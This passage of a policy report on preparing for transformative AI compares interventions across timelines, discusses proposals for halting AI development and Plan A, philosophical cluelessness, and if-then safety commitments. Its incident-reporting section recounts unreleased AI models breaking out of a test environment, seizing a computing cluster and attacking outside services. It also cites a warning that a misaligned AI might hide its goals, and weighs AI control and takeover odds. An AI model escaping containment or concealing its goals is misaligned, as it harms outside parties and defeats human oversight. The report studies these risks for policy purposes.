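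| Intervention | Hidden takeoff | Visible decade | Slow diffusion | Long stall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent evaluation | Useful if testers can work inside companies | Strong | Useful | Useful, but needs new tests |
| Technical expertise in government | Useful if already hired | Strong | Strong | Useful |
| Incident reporting | Weak* | Strong* | Useful* | Useful* |
| Security of model weights | Strong if already built | Strong* | Useful* | Weak* |
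| Alignment research | Useful, but probably too slow | Strong* | Useful* | May not carry over* |
| Chip export controls | Useful* | Useful early, may backfire later | May backfire* | Likely to backfire* |
| Agreed halt | Strong, but hard to arrange in time | Strong if it lasts | Costly* | Weak* |
| National race to lead | Harmful | Harmful* | Weak* | Wasteful* |
| Training new researchers | Weak | Strong | Strong* | Strong |

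### Measures that don't depend on the date

Sarma and colleagues divide policies by how much their value depends on when transformative AI arrives. Some are worth having whether it comes in 2030, in 2050 or through a new approach. For governments, these include technical expertise, the ability to evaluate AI systems, ways to track trends in capability, and forums for international coordination. For AI companies, they include safety research, and for research funders, better forecasting and measurement. Other policies make sense only on a particular timeline, such as strict safety requirements in the next few years if transformative AI is near, or waiting to see what happens to jobs if it is far off. Governments that choose such policies should state the timeline they are assuming and plan to revisit it.

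This division deals only with dates. Sarma and colleagues also want continued support for American AI research and computing infrastructure, whatever the timeline. People who mainly fear Chinese dominance may agree, but those who mainly fear an AI takeover may not want faster development on any timeline.

Independent evaluation holds up in all four scenarios, but in a hidden takeoff it depends on access to the companies. In August 2026, Epoch AI's benchmarks showed no recent acceleration in AI capabilities, according to IFP. METR, which had worked inside Anthropic, reported in November that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. Both findings may be right, because they cover different dates and different sets of models. Still, a government that relied on outside tests would have learned of the change later. IFP wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation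 to have 184 staff and place some of them inside the leading companies.

Officials also have to understand the results. IFP would make the center a hub for the rest of the government, so that its tests inform the health agencies' work on biological risks, the National Security Agency's on hacking and the Treasury's on financial risks. In a hidden takeoff, a government can use only the experts it has already hired, and those experts can do little without legal powers. The evidence that expertise helps is indirect, because no government has yet handled a major AI crisis.

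The case for incident reporting grew stronger in July 2026, when unreleased OpenAI models worked together to break out of a test environment, take over one of the company's computing clusters and attack outside services, including the AI platform Hugging Face. IFP notes that neither California's nor New York's AI safety law would have required OpenAI to disclose this. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in Congress the same month, would require companies to report critical incidents within 72 hours, even for models they use only internally.

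Reports help most in a visible decade, when people have time to learn from small failures before large ones. In a hidden takeoff, there may be too few small failures, or they may go unreported because nobody notices them. Kokotajlo warns in an interview (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026) that a capable AI with the wrong goals might conceal them until it no longer needs to.

### The costs of preparing too early or too late

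People often argue that governments should prepare for transformative AI to arrive early, because being unprepared would do more harm than preparing too soon. If it arrives in the early 2030s and nobody is ready, companies may deploy dangerous capabilities without safeguards, and regulation may be chaotic. If it arrives in 2050, a country that started preparing in the 2020s has only paid for its testing laboratories and experts earlier than it needed to.

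Sarma and colleagues also give the opposing case. Money spent on speculative dangers isn't available for present ones. Badly designed rules can protect large companies from start-ups, discourage open models and hold back AI tools that defenders need. These losses are easy to overlook because nobody can count inventions that people never pursued.

Sarma and colleagues respond by looking for measures that are useful whether timelines are short or long. A testing laboratory is one, since it would have plenty to do even if it opened ten years early. This approach doesn't settle whether to license AI developers or halt training, where a mistake in either direction could do serious harm. On security, though, they want governments to assume the shorter of the plausible timelines, because a dangerous capability that catches a country unprepared would do far more harm than investing in testing too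 early.

### How more time changes the verdict

Security of model weights matters most in a hidden takeoff, when a thief could get the most powerful model in the world. In a long stall, a thief would gain less from today's weights, because other developers would have time to catch up. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on what a government-backed project would need, warns that companies can't add security at the end, because infrastructure takes years to build and nobody can redesign a chip quickly. Even when security works, it doesn't restrain the company that owns the model or stop rivals from training their own models on that model's answers.

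Alignment research has the opposite problem, because a hidden takeoff may leave too little time for it. Kokotajlo doubts that even a decade would be enough if only humans did the research, but he thinks a few years might be enough with trustworthy, expert-level AI helpers. There is some evidence that AI can help. IFP reports that in one Anthropic project on an open AI safety problem, the company's models improved performance by 97 percent, compared with 23 percent for two human researchers who had a similar amount of time. This was a single problem with a measurable result, so it is weak evidence about problems where nobody knows how to check the answer.

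Chip export controls can go from useful to harmful as timelines lengthen. If AI transforms the world by 2028, controls will have limited China's computing power at the critical time. Ord writes in his Forethought essay that by 2035, Chinese firms will have had 13 years to get good at making their own chips. He adds that the White House considered this danger when it drafted the controls but was thinking about shorter timelines. China may also have invaded Taiwan by 2035 and cut off the West's largest source of chips.

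Policy can change much sooner than that. In December 2025, President Trump announced that American firms could sell high-end chips to China if the government received 25 percent of the revenue, according to FDD's *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips* (2025). China reportedly planned to limit purchases of some of these chips and exclude them from its subsidies, which suggests that it already wants its firms to buy Chinese ones. A country that imposes controls and then relaxes them may give its rival a reason to become independent without slowing it for long. IFP would tighten controls on chipmaking equipment as well as on chips. The equipment controls make more sense on a long timeline, because they slow the growth of China's chip industry, which worries Ord.

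Training researchers, by contrast, becomes more valuable with more time. When Ord met Allan Dafoe about ten years ago, Dafoe was trying to found the field of AI governance, which now has hundreds of practitioners. Giving What We Can, a charity that Ord co-founded in 2009, has grown to more than 10,000 members. Both would have looked like poor investments if judged only on their first three years.

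Suppose an experienced researcher gives up a year of her own work to train three people. They start contributing in four years, and each year of their work is worth half a year of hers. If transformative AI arrives in three years, she has lost a year of work. If it arrives in ten, they have each worked for six years, and their work is worth 3 × 6 × ½ = 9 years of hers. If these are the only two possibilities, she should train them if the chance of the later date is above 1/9, or about 11 percent.

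This leaves out Ord's point that the field is more neglected now than it will be later. If a year of her work now is worth five later years, the break-even point rises to 5/9, or about 56 percent. The numbers are invented, but they show how two people with the same timeline might disagree about training if only one of them thinks the field is desperately short of people this year.

### Resilience or non-proliferation

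Weight security, export controls and limits on open models are forms of *non-proliferation*, keeping powerful AI away from people who might misuse it. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should rely mainly on *resilience*, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it.

Narayanan and Kapoor think non-proliferation will fail because the knowledge needed to build powerful models is already widespread and the cost of building a given model keeps falling. Governments would therefore need ever harsher controls to keep the same model from people who would misuse it. Concentrating AI in a few companies would also give those companies more power, and a single flaw in one model could affect everyone who uses it. Resilience relies more on defences outside the model. For example, a bank can fix its software before a hacker attacks it, whichever AI the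 hacker uses. Narayanan and Kapoor also favour incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and competition between developers. They point out that most of these measures would help even if their own forecast is wrong, whereas drastic controls could do a lot of harm if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology.

People who expect a fast takeoff reply that defenders may not have time. IFP, which supports resilience, warns that some fields may be "offense-dominant", meaning that attackers can use a new capability before anyone can build and distribute a defence. MIRI gives biological weapons as an example in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025). Software companies can sometimes release a patch within days, but developing a new vaccine and giving it to billions of people takes much longer.

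Open models create a further problem on this view. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* quotes the AI Futures Project's estimate that, without a slowdown, AI would need only two months to go from beating top human experts to superintelligence. A secret project that downloaded an expert-level model could reach superintelligence before anyone discovered the project. Resilience also depends on surviving the first failure, and people might not recover from an AI takeover.

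The disagreement is therefore mostly about which scenario to expect. If AI diffuses slowly, the case for resilience is stronger, because defenders have decades to adapt and models will probably spread despite controls. In a hidden takeoff, keeping weights secure for even six months could matter a great deal. The two approaches also overlap. IFP wants more money for defences against hacking and disease as well as tighter controls on chips. The AI Futures Project wants companies to publish their research methods and sell access to their best models, but keep the weights private.

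### MIRI's four paths

MIRI compares four ways that governments might respond to advanced AI. In *Light-Touch*, private companies keep developing it with little regulation, roughly as now. In a *US National Project*, the American government races to build advanced AI and uses it to control AI development everywhere. Under *Threat of Sabotage*, progress stays slow because countries threaten to attack each other's AI projects. In *Off Switch and Halt*, countries build the ability to stop dangerous AI development together and later use it.

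| Path | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful regime or values become permanent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |

MIRI favours a halt because it thinks companies are close to building superintelligence and have no reliable way to control it. It expects human extinction if they succeed soon. Learning to build such systems safely could take decades, so it wants development to stop until researchers have good reason to be confident. It also argues that people who doubt this should still want the means to halt development, because the monitoring involved would also help against terrorism and other national security threats.

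The ratings are MIRI's own judgement, and they don't include the difficulty of getting countries to agree. MIRI lists this separately as a drawback, and admits that a halt is "not a complete strategy". *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) considers sanctions and destroying infrastructure as responses to a country that breaks the treaty, and notes how hard it is to tell harmless from dangerous computing. A treaty that countries enforce by destroying each other's data centres may not deserve a low rating for risk of war. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which includes a full draft treaty, acknowledges that inspections could leak secrets and that industry and financial markets would suffer.

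A halt would also help less in the other scenarios. If AI diffuses slowly, a halt would delay useful products to guard against a danger that may be far off. If progress stalls for a long time, the new approach that ends the stall might need few chips, so inspectors who watch large data centres could miss it.

The national race holds up less well. One central project could apply the same safeguards everywhere and keep the technology from terrorists. But MIRI lists seven things that would have to go right, including keeping the lead, avoiding war, controlling the AI and preventing a seizure of power at home. If each had an 80 percent chance, given that the earlier ones had gone right, the chance of all seven going right would be only about a fifth. Abiri (2025) argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that countries make themselves less safe when they drop safety rules to win. If AI spreads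 slowly, a country might gain more by helping ordinary firms adopt it than by building the best model.

### AI 2040: Plan A

The AI Futures Project followed *AI 2027* with a proposal, *AI 2040*, in July 2026. *AI 2040* is also a year-by-year story, but the team calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, summarises the steps. In 2029 the American president proposes a deal and China accepts. Owners of large data centres declare their chips, inspectors from each country visit the other, and all new training stops, although people can go on using existing models. Training resumes in 2030 under four principles:

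- Countries slow down whenever they need more time to be confident that AI is safe.
- Companies publish almost all their AI research, while customers' use stays private.
- Other companies and countries catch up, so that nobody has a monopoly.
- Progress stays reversible. It comes mainly from larger data centres, which governments can switch off, and less from new algorithms, which nobody can take back.

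By 2035, AI matches the best human experts in every field, and countries pause again. They keep these systems in guarded data centres and set them to work on alignment. In 2040 people trust them enough to hand over some authority and let them develop superintelligence.

The team also plans for a breakdown of the deal. China builds its new data centres in Canada and the United States builds its own in Mongolia, so each country's new centres are exposed to the other's forces. If the deal collapses, both lose the computing power they have added.

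Plan A depends on several assumptions, the most basic being that superintelligence would otherwise arrive soon. Alexander concedes in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that if the 2040s bring only a few impressive innovations, "none of this really matters". Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, takes the plan seriously but says that anyone who doesn't expect superintelligence soon should oppose it. So Plan A suits the hidden takeoff, which it would turn into something like the visible decade, but it would help little in a slow diffusion or a long stall.

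The team also assumes that American leaders act wisely, while everyone else behaves as they normally would. China agrees partly because it is losing the race. Inspectors must find about 98.5 percent of existing chips, and a secret project using the rest must take more than a decade to reach superintelligence. Guards must be able to control expert-level AIs that may not share human aims, and those AIs must help solve alignment.

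The deal's weakest point may be its timing. A member of the team writes in *Additional research for Plan A* that the deal looks very good if it begins a year before AI companies reach the Automated Coder, as it does in the story, but that secret projects become much more worrying if it begins later. The story's deal starts in 2029. In November 2026, everyone on the team expected a superhuman AI researcher, a harder milestone, in 2027. If they are right, the deal would have to start almost immediately.

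#### Dry tinder

Tom Davidson raises a different problem in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. During the slowdown, the world builds enormous numbers of chips. If the deal then collapses, someone could use them to create superintelligence much faster than if there had been no deal. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. Computing power grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040, so the explosion would be 5² = 25 times as fast in 2033 and 5⁴ = 625 times as fast in 2040. An explosion that would originally have taken a year would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

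Davidson doubts that countries would destroy the data centres in time. If the United States broke the deal and China responded as planned, China would lose its own data centres too, along with the factories and robots that by then would make up most of its economy. China might therefore prefer to join the race.

How much this matters depends on how dangerous AI would be without the plan. Suppose the chance of an AI takeover is 5 percent if the deal holds and 90 percent if it collapses. Someone who thinks a takeover is 60 percent likely without a deal should support the plan if the chance of collapse is below (60 − 5)/(90 − 5), or about 65 percent. Someone who thinks a takeover is only 10 percent likely without a deal should support it only if the chance of collapse is below about 6 percent. These numbers are invented, but Davidson makes the same point about pessimists and optimists.

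Davidson suggests limiting the number of chips first and letting software improve slowly. The team chose the opposite because algorithms can leak to secret projects and chips can't. Davidson accepts that his approach has this drawback, and that larger models may be easier to keep safe than cleverer ones. But countries that start by limiting chips can build more later, whereas they will be reluctant to destroy chips if they have built too many.

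The Plan A team thinks MIRI's halt would be better than its own plan if the deal would last and more capable AI wouldn't help much with safety research. It prefers Plan A because it expects a complete halt to collapse within about a decade. Nate Soares of MIRI doubts that Plan A would work as written, but thinks trying it might produce evidence that persuades leaders to halt.

### Are the safe choices too weak?

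Testing and government expertise are useful in every scenario, and incident reporting is useful in all but the hidden takeoff. But none of them would stop a company about to lose control of a superintelligent AI. Alexander thinks regulating "a little more" won't be enough. A government might choose these measures because nobody objects to them, then find that they fail in the one scenario where failure is permanent. Ma's doubt that a good middle path exists also applies here.

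Lifland has estimated how well stronger plans would do if the American government attempted each one from early 2029, and five members of the team have estimated how likely each is to happen. Hamamoto reports the figures:

| Plan | Chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI | Chance that it happens |
|---|---|---|
| Race at nearly full speed | 25% | 25–50% |
| The leading company spends some of its lead on safety | 40% | 10–20% |
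| Domestic regulation buys time | 45% | 8–25% |
| Sabotage China's AI projects and use the lead for safety | 50% | 8–15% |
| Plan A | 72% | 3–15% |

Lifland says he is "very much not confident" in his exact estimates, which are based on something like a fast takeoff, but they still help to show how much more a stronger measure could achieve. He estimates that replacing a race with Plan A raises the chance of avoiding a takeover by 47 points, compared with 20 for replacing it with domestic regulation. A campaign that makes Plan A one percentage point more likely therefore does as much good as one that makes domestic regulation about 2.4 points more likely. If Congress is much easier to persuade than two rival governments, domestic regulation is the better use of effort, even for someone who expects the worst scenario.

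Broadly useful measures and drastic ones may be compatible. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. A mixed portfolio could work similarly, with a government adopting the broadly useful measures now and also paying for whatever it would need to do something drastic later.

Technology for checking what happens inside data centres is the clearest example of an intervention that holds up across scenarios. MIRI's proposed halt and the AI Futures Project's Plan A both depend on it, and it could also help governments enforce export controls. IFP doesn't think that today's AI justifies a slowdown, but it recommends that the government develop this technology with industry, run prize competitions and help to build one data centre that outsiders can fully verify. If AI stalls, the country would lose at most the money it spent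 on the technology. Rodriguez and Cox give Kokotajlo's estimate that the initial hardware would cost less than $10 billion, and that it would add between 0.1 and 1 percent to the cost of each new data centre.

A portfolio has other drawbacks. Each part gets less money and attention than it would as the only priority, and officials have limited time even when money is plentiful. Some parts also work against each other. Tighter export controls may preserve the American lead that makes China willing to negotiate, but they also make it harder for the two countries to trust each other. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends keeping talks about export controls separate from safety talks, and predicts that limits on releasing models will be possible only after the two sides have slowly built confidence. A state that can switch off any data centre could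 also use that power against political opponents or companies it dislikes.

Preparing for a drastic measure doesn't guarantee that it will be ready in time. Alexander expects the verification devices to take one or two years to develop. If AI automates AI research in 2027, governments will have to rely on cruder methods, such as counting chips, sending inspectors and stopping all new training until they have something better.

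## When it is unclear whether an intervention helps or harms

All the ways of comparing interventions so far require someone to score each intervention in each scenario. Anyone who rates a measure "useful" assumes that the effects they left out wouldn't make it harmful overall. *Sign uncertainty* means not knowing whether an intervention does more good than harm. With chip export controls, people can at least explain how the harm would happen. Sign uncertainty is harder to deal with when nobody has worked out, or even thought of, the effects that could change whether an intervention helps or harms overall. Adding more scenarios may not help in that case.

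### Simple and complex cluelessness

Philosophers call this problem *cluelessness*. The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), distinguishes a simple form from a complex one.

Her example of the simple form is helping an old lady across the road. Helping her changes the timing of both your journeys home. This delays other people by a few seconds and eventually changes which children some of them conceive. Those children do things that other children wouldn't have done, and the effects continue for thousands of years. Together, these effects almost certainly matter more than the help did.

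They are also unlikely to cancel out. If 10,000 independent effects each have an even chance of adding or subtracting 1, the total will on average be about 80 away from zero. So nobody can know whether helping her made history better. Greaves thinks this shouldn't affect the decision. For every story in which helping her leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible one in which walking past does. The hidden effects therefore add nothing to the expected value of helping, and the decision should rest on the visible benefit.

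In the complex form, we have specific reasons to expect the hidden effects to be good and others to expect them to be bad, with no clear way to weigh them. Greaves's example is a charity that hands out bednets against malaria. Charity evaluators count the young children it saves. But saving children also changes population size, and people disagree about whether the world is already overpopulated. Foreign-funded health services may also lead governments to provide less health care themselves. The arguments on each side aren't symmetrical, so we can't assume they cancel out just because they are inconclusive.

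*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that this distinction fails and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than Greaves believes. The distinction is still useful for sorting examples. An AI safety researcher who catches an earlier train faces the simple kind of cluelessness about its effects. She faces the complex kind if she publishes a way to make models easier to control, because companies might use it to prevent accidents, or they might feel safe enough to release riskier models sooner.

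Greaves points out that ordinary decisions, such as whether to go to war, raise taxes or have children, have the same structure. Most people make such choices without being paralysed. She concludes that donors may be worrying too much, or that her account may have missed the real source of their worry.

### The argument from unawareness

Anthony DiGiovanni (2026), in an essay also titled *Cluelessness*, argues for the more radical conclusion that the aim of doing the most good for everyone, however distant in space or time, gives people no reason to prefer any action to any other. We can reconstruct his argument in six steps.

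1. On this view, one action is better than another only if its total consequences are better in expectation. It isn't enough that the action seems sensible.
2. Many of the possibilities that matter haven't occurred to anyone. He calls this *unawareness*. Someone who had never heard of the alignment problem, for example, might rush to build superintelligence in order to prevent other catastrophes.
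3. The possibilities people do know about are coarse. "Misaligned AI takes over" covers a huge variety of futures, some much worse than others.
4. Those possibilities are also a biased sample, like a badly chosen set of scenarios. People notice what interests them or what their friends discuss, and nobody knows which way this tilts their conclusions.
5. Very little therefore constrains how much weight to give everything else. Many sets of probabilities are equally defensible, and each gives a different expected value. The result is an *imprecise expected value*, a range instead of a single number.
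6. One action is better than another only if it comes out ahead under every defensible set of probabilities. He doesn't think any action passes this test when the whole future counts.

DiGiovanni illustrates the argument with work on AI control, meaning methods that stop an AI from doing damage even if it has the wrong goals. Here is one set of guesses from his case study, in arbitrary units of value:

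| Long-run future | Change in its probability | Value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rogue AI settles space | −2 points | 0.7 | −0.0140 |
| Benevolent humans settle space | +1 point | 2.0 | +0.0200 |
| Malevolent humans settle space | +0.1 points | −0.2 | −0.0002 |
| Anything else | +0.9 points | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | +0.0058 |

If the benevolent humans' future is worth 0.2 instead of 2, the total falls to −0.0122, and AI control does harm. Many people will reject a value of 0.2, because it makes the future under well-meaning humans worse than the future under a rogue AI. But the total is negative for any value below 1.42. AI control can therefore do harm even if the humans' future is twice as good as the AI's, because nearly half of the probability taken from the rogue AI goes to futures worth nothing.

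The argument applies only to people with this very broad aim. A minister who wants her country's citizens to survive the next 20 years can count preventing an AI takeover as a benefit without comparing ways of settling space. DiGiovanni also accepts that values such as honesty and compassion can still guide people. But the minister may not know whether a particular measure makes a takeover more or less likely, which is a smaller version of the same problem.

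### What would fix the sign

Suppose a funder is considering a programme with a known benefit of 10. The expected value of the effects that nobody has modelled could be anywhere from −30 to +30, so the total is between −20 and +40, and the programme might do a lot of harm or a lot of good.

This is different from a tie, where a slight improvement would make the programme better than doing nothing. Here, raising the known benefit to 11 moves the range to −19 to +41, so the funder still can't say whether the programme helps.

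She could settle the question by showing that the unmodelled effects are no worse than −10, since the total then couldn't be negative. A known benefit of more than 30 would also settle it. Or she could assign probabilities to the unmodelled effects. If she assumes that good and bad ones are equally likely and equally large, they average zero and the programme's expected value is 10. The expected value is positive for any average above −10, but she needs a reason to believe the average is that high.

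Comparing two similar programmes can be easier. Suppose two organisations test AI models in the same way, with known benefits of 10 and 4. Their unmodelled effects are the same because they come from testing itself. The ranges for their total effects overlap heavily, at −20 to +40 and −26 to +34, but the first organisation is better by 6 whatever the unmodelled effects are. A funder who isn't sure that testing helps can still know which organisation to choose if she funds one.

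### Two disputed cases

#### Making models safer and easier to sell

In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to give more answers like the ones people prefer. Safety researchers helped develop it as a step towards making AI do what people want. It also helped turn language models into products such as ChatGPT.

Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF from 2017 to 2020, defends that choice in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He is unpersuaded by the arguments that the research did more harm than good. But he doesn't think RLHF research is automatically good, and he warns against treating progress on it as progress on alignment.

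A critic disagrees in a reply to the essay, arguing that training a chatbot on examples of good answers would have been much harder and would have given developers less control over what it said. The critic says this control mattered because earlier chatbots had failed largely by saying controversial things. The other side of the exchange suggested that John Schulman's team had built ChatGPT. The critic responds that Schulman was motivated by safety, so his work isn't evidence that people without that motive would have done it anyway.

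Nobody knows how much later a similar product would have appeared without RLHF. In a related debate about whether Anthropic's existence had sped up AI, one participant guessed that it had, by three to five months, mostly because it had probably led to ChatGPT and GPT-4 coming out earlier. Another replied that releasing a product months early doesn't bring transformative AI forward by the same amount.

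Suppose a piece of safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point but also brings transformative AI forward by four months. The research does more harm than good if each lost year of preparation raises the chance of catastrophe by more than three percentage points. People may disagree about all three numbers, but they can debate each one separately.

#### Warnings that attract builders

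People who warn about superintelligence also tell ambitious listeners that it is possible and would be extremely powerful. In February 2023, Sam Altman wrote on Twitter that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and most pessimistic of those people, had done more than anyone to accelerate AGI. He said Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding and been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been teasing a critic, but OpenAI's founders did mention the dangers of AI when they announced the organisation in 2015.

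Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, writes that the safety community persuaded several of the most influential AI researchers that AGI is risky, but that most of them still don't seem to think clearly about it. He finds it hard to imagine a coherent strategy behind SSI, a company whose stated goal is to build safe superintelligence. Elsewhere he complains that many people say the safety movement has sped up AI, but almost nobody studies how to avoid similar mistakes.

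Defenders of the warnings can point out that without them, far fewer people would be working on alignment, testing and AI law, and that someone else might have built the same systems a little later. The computing power used to train leading models was already growing quickly before OpenAI existed, which supports the second point. But that growth might have slowed without a company willing to invest so much in scale. The evidence shows that the warnings contributed to both safety and capabilities, but not which gained more.

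### Replies

#### Use precise probabilities anyway

The funder can't avoid choosing, because turning the programme down is also a choice. She could use a single best estimate of the unmodelled effects, and Greaves allows that this may be the right response. The programme is worth 8 if she estimates those effects at −2, and −2 if she estimates them at −12. DiGiovanni objects that choosing either estimate is arbitrary when the evidence doesn't favour one over the other.

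Another version of this reply requires only that people's judgements be slightly better than chance. Suppose people correctly judge whether an action helps or harms 51 percent of the time, and the possible gains and losses are equally large. Acting on their judgement then gains 2 percent of the amount at stake on average. DiGiovanni answers that there is no direct evidence that people do better than chance when the whole future is at stake. The same biases that affect which possibilities people notice could make their judgements worse than chance.

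Ngo has objected that people also lack precise models of everyday problems, yet nobody thinks they are clueless about those. *The Train to Arbitraryland*, an entry in an essay competition about DiGiovanni's argument, similarly asks how well someone must understand a problem to trust a best guess about it. DiGiovanni thinks a best guess can't be trusted once it depends on arbitrary choices about the details. In his view, people can usually trust their best guesses about everyday problems, because they understand how their actions work and have succeeded in similar cases.

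Planners can go ahead with a best guess if every estimate they can defend agrees on whether a policy helps or harms. Hiring technical experts into government probably meets this test, because governments have done it many times and know roughly what happens. A worldwide halt to AI development probably doesn't, because governments have never halted a technology worldwide while companies were racing to build it.

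#### Assume that unknown effects cancel out

If the unmodelled effects average zero, the funder's programme is worth 10. Assuming they do works for simple cluelessness, where each hidden effect has an equally likely opposite. DiGiovanni argues that the assumption fails once people discover new considerations. Suppose someone campaigns for the welfare of digital minds and then learns that public sympathy for AI could help a misaligned system take power. She should probably become more suspicious of the effects she still hasn't thought of. It isn't clear how much more, but there is no reason to expect those effects to average exactly zero.

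One reader answered that this danger seems far-fetched. If people look hard for ways a plan could backfire and find only unlikely ones, that is some evidence that there are few likely ones. This is a good point, and the funder can act on it by paying critics to look. She will learn less if the critics share her assumptions. For example, an outsider from the software industry might have noticed early on that people would pay for a more helpful chatbot.

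#### Aim at nearer outcomes

In *Musings on non-consequentialist altruism under deep unawareness*, DiGiovanni responds to an example from the writer Magnus Vinding, in which we pass a stranger in torment and rightly help, even if we can't say whether helping improves the world overall. *Start with Reasons, Not Global Welfare*, another competition entry, also recommends starting with the reasons for and against an action instead of its effect on total welfare.

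A more formal version, called *bracketing*, sets aside the effects someone is clueless about and decides on the rest. DiGiovanni thinks that people who accept it should arguably put near-term causes first. His main doubt is that the answer depends on how people group the effects. For example, a donor who is confident that bednets save lives could set aside all other effects and donate. But she could also single out one possible future with an astronomical number of happy people, be confident that her donation makes it slightly less likely, and decide against donating after setting aside everything else, including the lives saved. In *Resolving radical cluelessness with metanormative bracketing* (2025), he proposes applying bracketing to moral views themselves, so that people can act on other moral reasons where impartial altruism gives no answer.

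Most governments already judge policies by nearer outcomes. In AI policy, they could check whether companies report more incidents or whether testers find dangerous capabilities before release. They can correct mistakes about these outcomes, which nobody can do for effects a million years away. RLHF succeeded by this standard because it made models more helpful and less offensive, but those improvements were also why the models sold. Anyone who uses nearer outcomes therefore also needs to track side effects such as investment and release dates.

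#### Keep options open

The funder could save her money, study the programme and decide later. Suppose that by waiting she would learn the programme's true effect, but the delay would halve whatever it achieves. She could then cancel it if it would do harm, so her result would be between 0 and +20, compared with −20 to +40 if she acts now. Neither choice is better in every case, because waiting removes the risk of harm but achieves 20 less if the programme turns out to be as good as possible.

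Waiting can also have side effects. DiGiovanni suggests other donors might follow her example and save money they would have spent on something urgent. Her research might also lead her to a worse project than she would otherwise have chosen. These effects seem small for a single donor, and a government mainly worried about permanent mistakes has good reason to prefer measures it can reverse.

The bigger weakness is that waiting may not reveal the answer. Ngo writes that funders find it difficult to tell which research was good even in hindsight, and people still disagree about RLHF years after ChatGPT came out. Time may also run out. If AI companies automate their research in 2027, a funder who waits until 2030 to decide has in effect decided not to act.

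#### Improve the concepts first

Ngo wants researchers to work on the concepts they use to think about AI before they recommend strategies, because he thinks many of these concepts are too vague to support firm conclusions. Even "extinction" is unclear in some cases, since people might disagree about whether humanity would be extinct if everyone had uploaded their mind to a computer. "Lock-in", meaning that some group's values become permanent, is much vaguer.

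In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, Ngo contrasts this with physics, where people have tested the main concepts against reality in many ways. Einstein changed what physicists meant by space and time, but very few of Newton's practical conclusions changed. Ngo thinks the same principles govern agents at every scale, so evidence from economics, sociology and politics could improve alignment research.

In a discussion under one of Ngo's posts, one participant doubted that poor concepts were the main problem. They thought the chaos of social and political events made it hard to tell whether past work on AI safety and governance had helped, and that removing the uncertainty might require running many simulations of societies like ours. Ngo replied that everything seems chaotic until people understand it. He said the planets' movements looked arbitrary before Kepler found his laws, and that the easiest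 way to simulate something is to have a good theory of it. The participant answered that some things really are chaotic, but agreed that it was unclear how much of politics is.

The two disputed cases suggest that both are partly right. A better understanding of the software business might have shown in 2017 that RLHF would help sell chatbots. It is harder to see what theory would have predicted that a few wealthy people would respond to warnings about AI by starting a company to build it.

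The other participant also argued that people don't need a deep theory before they act. They may need one to be more than 90 percent sure of a catastrophe, but a much lower probability is enough to justify precautions. This argument answers doubts about whether the danger is real, but it doesn't show that a particular precaution will reduce the danger, and Ngo is unsure whether most governance work will.

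New concepts can take decades to develop, so they may come too late for decisions about AI in the next few years. They also don't always make prediction possible. Meteorologists understand the atmosphere very well, and they have learned that they can't forecast the weather on a particular day much more than two weeks ahead. A better theory of politics might similarly show that nobody can predict what a campaign will lead to in ten years. Funders who knew that could stop paying for such predictions and judge campaigns on their likely effects over the next two years.

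## Setting conditions for changing course

A government that can foresee a measure's effects only a couple of years ahead can still adopt it if it decides beforehand what would make it change course. A *trigger* is an observable condition, fixed in advance, that prompts a review or a planned response. Sarma and colleagues suggest two triggers: AI systems completing several-week software projects on their own, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. If either happens, anyone who has planned for a long timeline should revise their assumptions.

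### What a trigger needs

Both suggestions include something to watch and a level. A usable trigger also settles who measures it, who must act, what they do and how long that takes. Here is an invented example with all six parts:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Indicator | Share of AI research tasks that AI completes without human help |
| Threshold | 50 percent at any one company |
| Who measures | Outside evaluators working inside the company, every two months |
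| Who must act | The head of the government's AI testing body |
| What they do | Require approval for each new training run |
| How long it takes | Nine months, if the law already exists |

If no agency is required to act, each can wait for another. Without an estimate of how long the response takes, nobody can tell whether the threshold is low enough to leave time for it.

Choosing an indicator requires as much care as setting its threshold. In October 2026, AI was writing more than 50 percent of Google DeepMind's code but making about 12 percent of changes on its own.

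### If-then commitments

AI companies already use triggers in their safety frameworks, the documents that set out how they will handle dangerous capabilities. Mengesha and colleagues describe these promises as *if-then commitments*: if a model reaches a stated capability, the company takes a stated measure. Nobody has to predict when this will happen, so people who expect it at different times can agree on the same commitment.

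The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, gives the example of a model that helps people with basic technical training make and use biological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic ranks such dangers by AI Safety Levels, OpenAI by "High" and "Critical" risk, and Google DeepMind by Critical Capability Levels. Mengesha credits all three companies with clear internal triggers, named decision-making bodies and firm promises to withhold a model that lacks the required safeguards.

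The main weakness is that each company checks its own models, and outsiders have no reliable way to confirm that a model has crossed a threshold. Thresholds also differ between companies. Anthropic has reserved the right to lower its required safeguards if another developer passes a threshold without them. This protects Anthropic from losing to a rival that takes less care, but it also lets one careless company weaken the commitments of others.

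#### A disputed threshold

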